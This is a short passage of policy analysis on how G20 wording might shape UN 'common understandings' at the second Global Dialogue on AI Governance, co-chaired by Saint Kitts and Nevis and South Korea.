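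A G20 text could next affect the wording of a UN one during the consultations on "common understandings". The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The co-chairs need governments to agree on priorities, so a government that dislikes "independent oversight" could offer "voluntary cooperation" from III.9 as the compromise. South Korea will have an interest in both texts because it is due to host the G20 in 2028.
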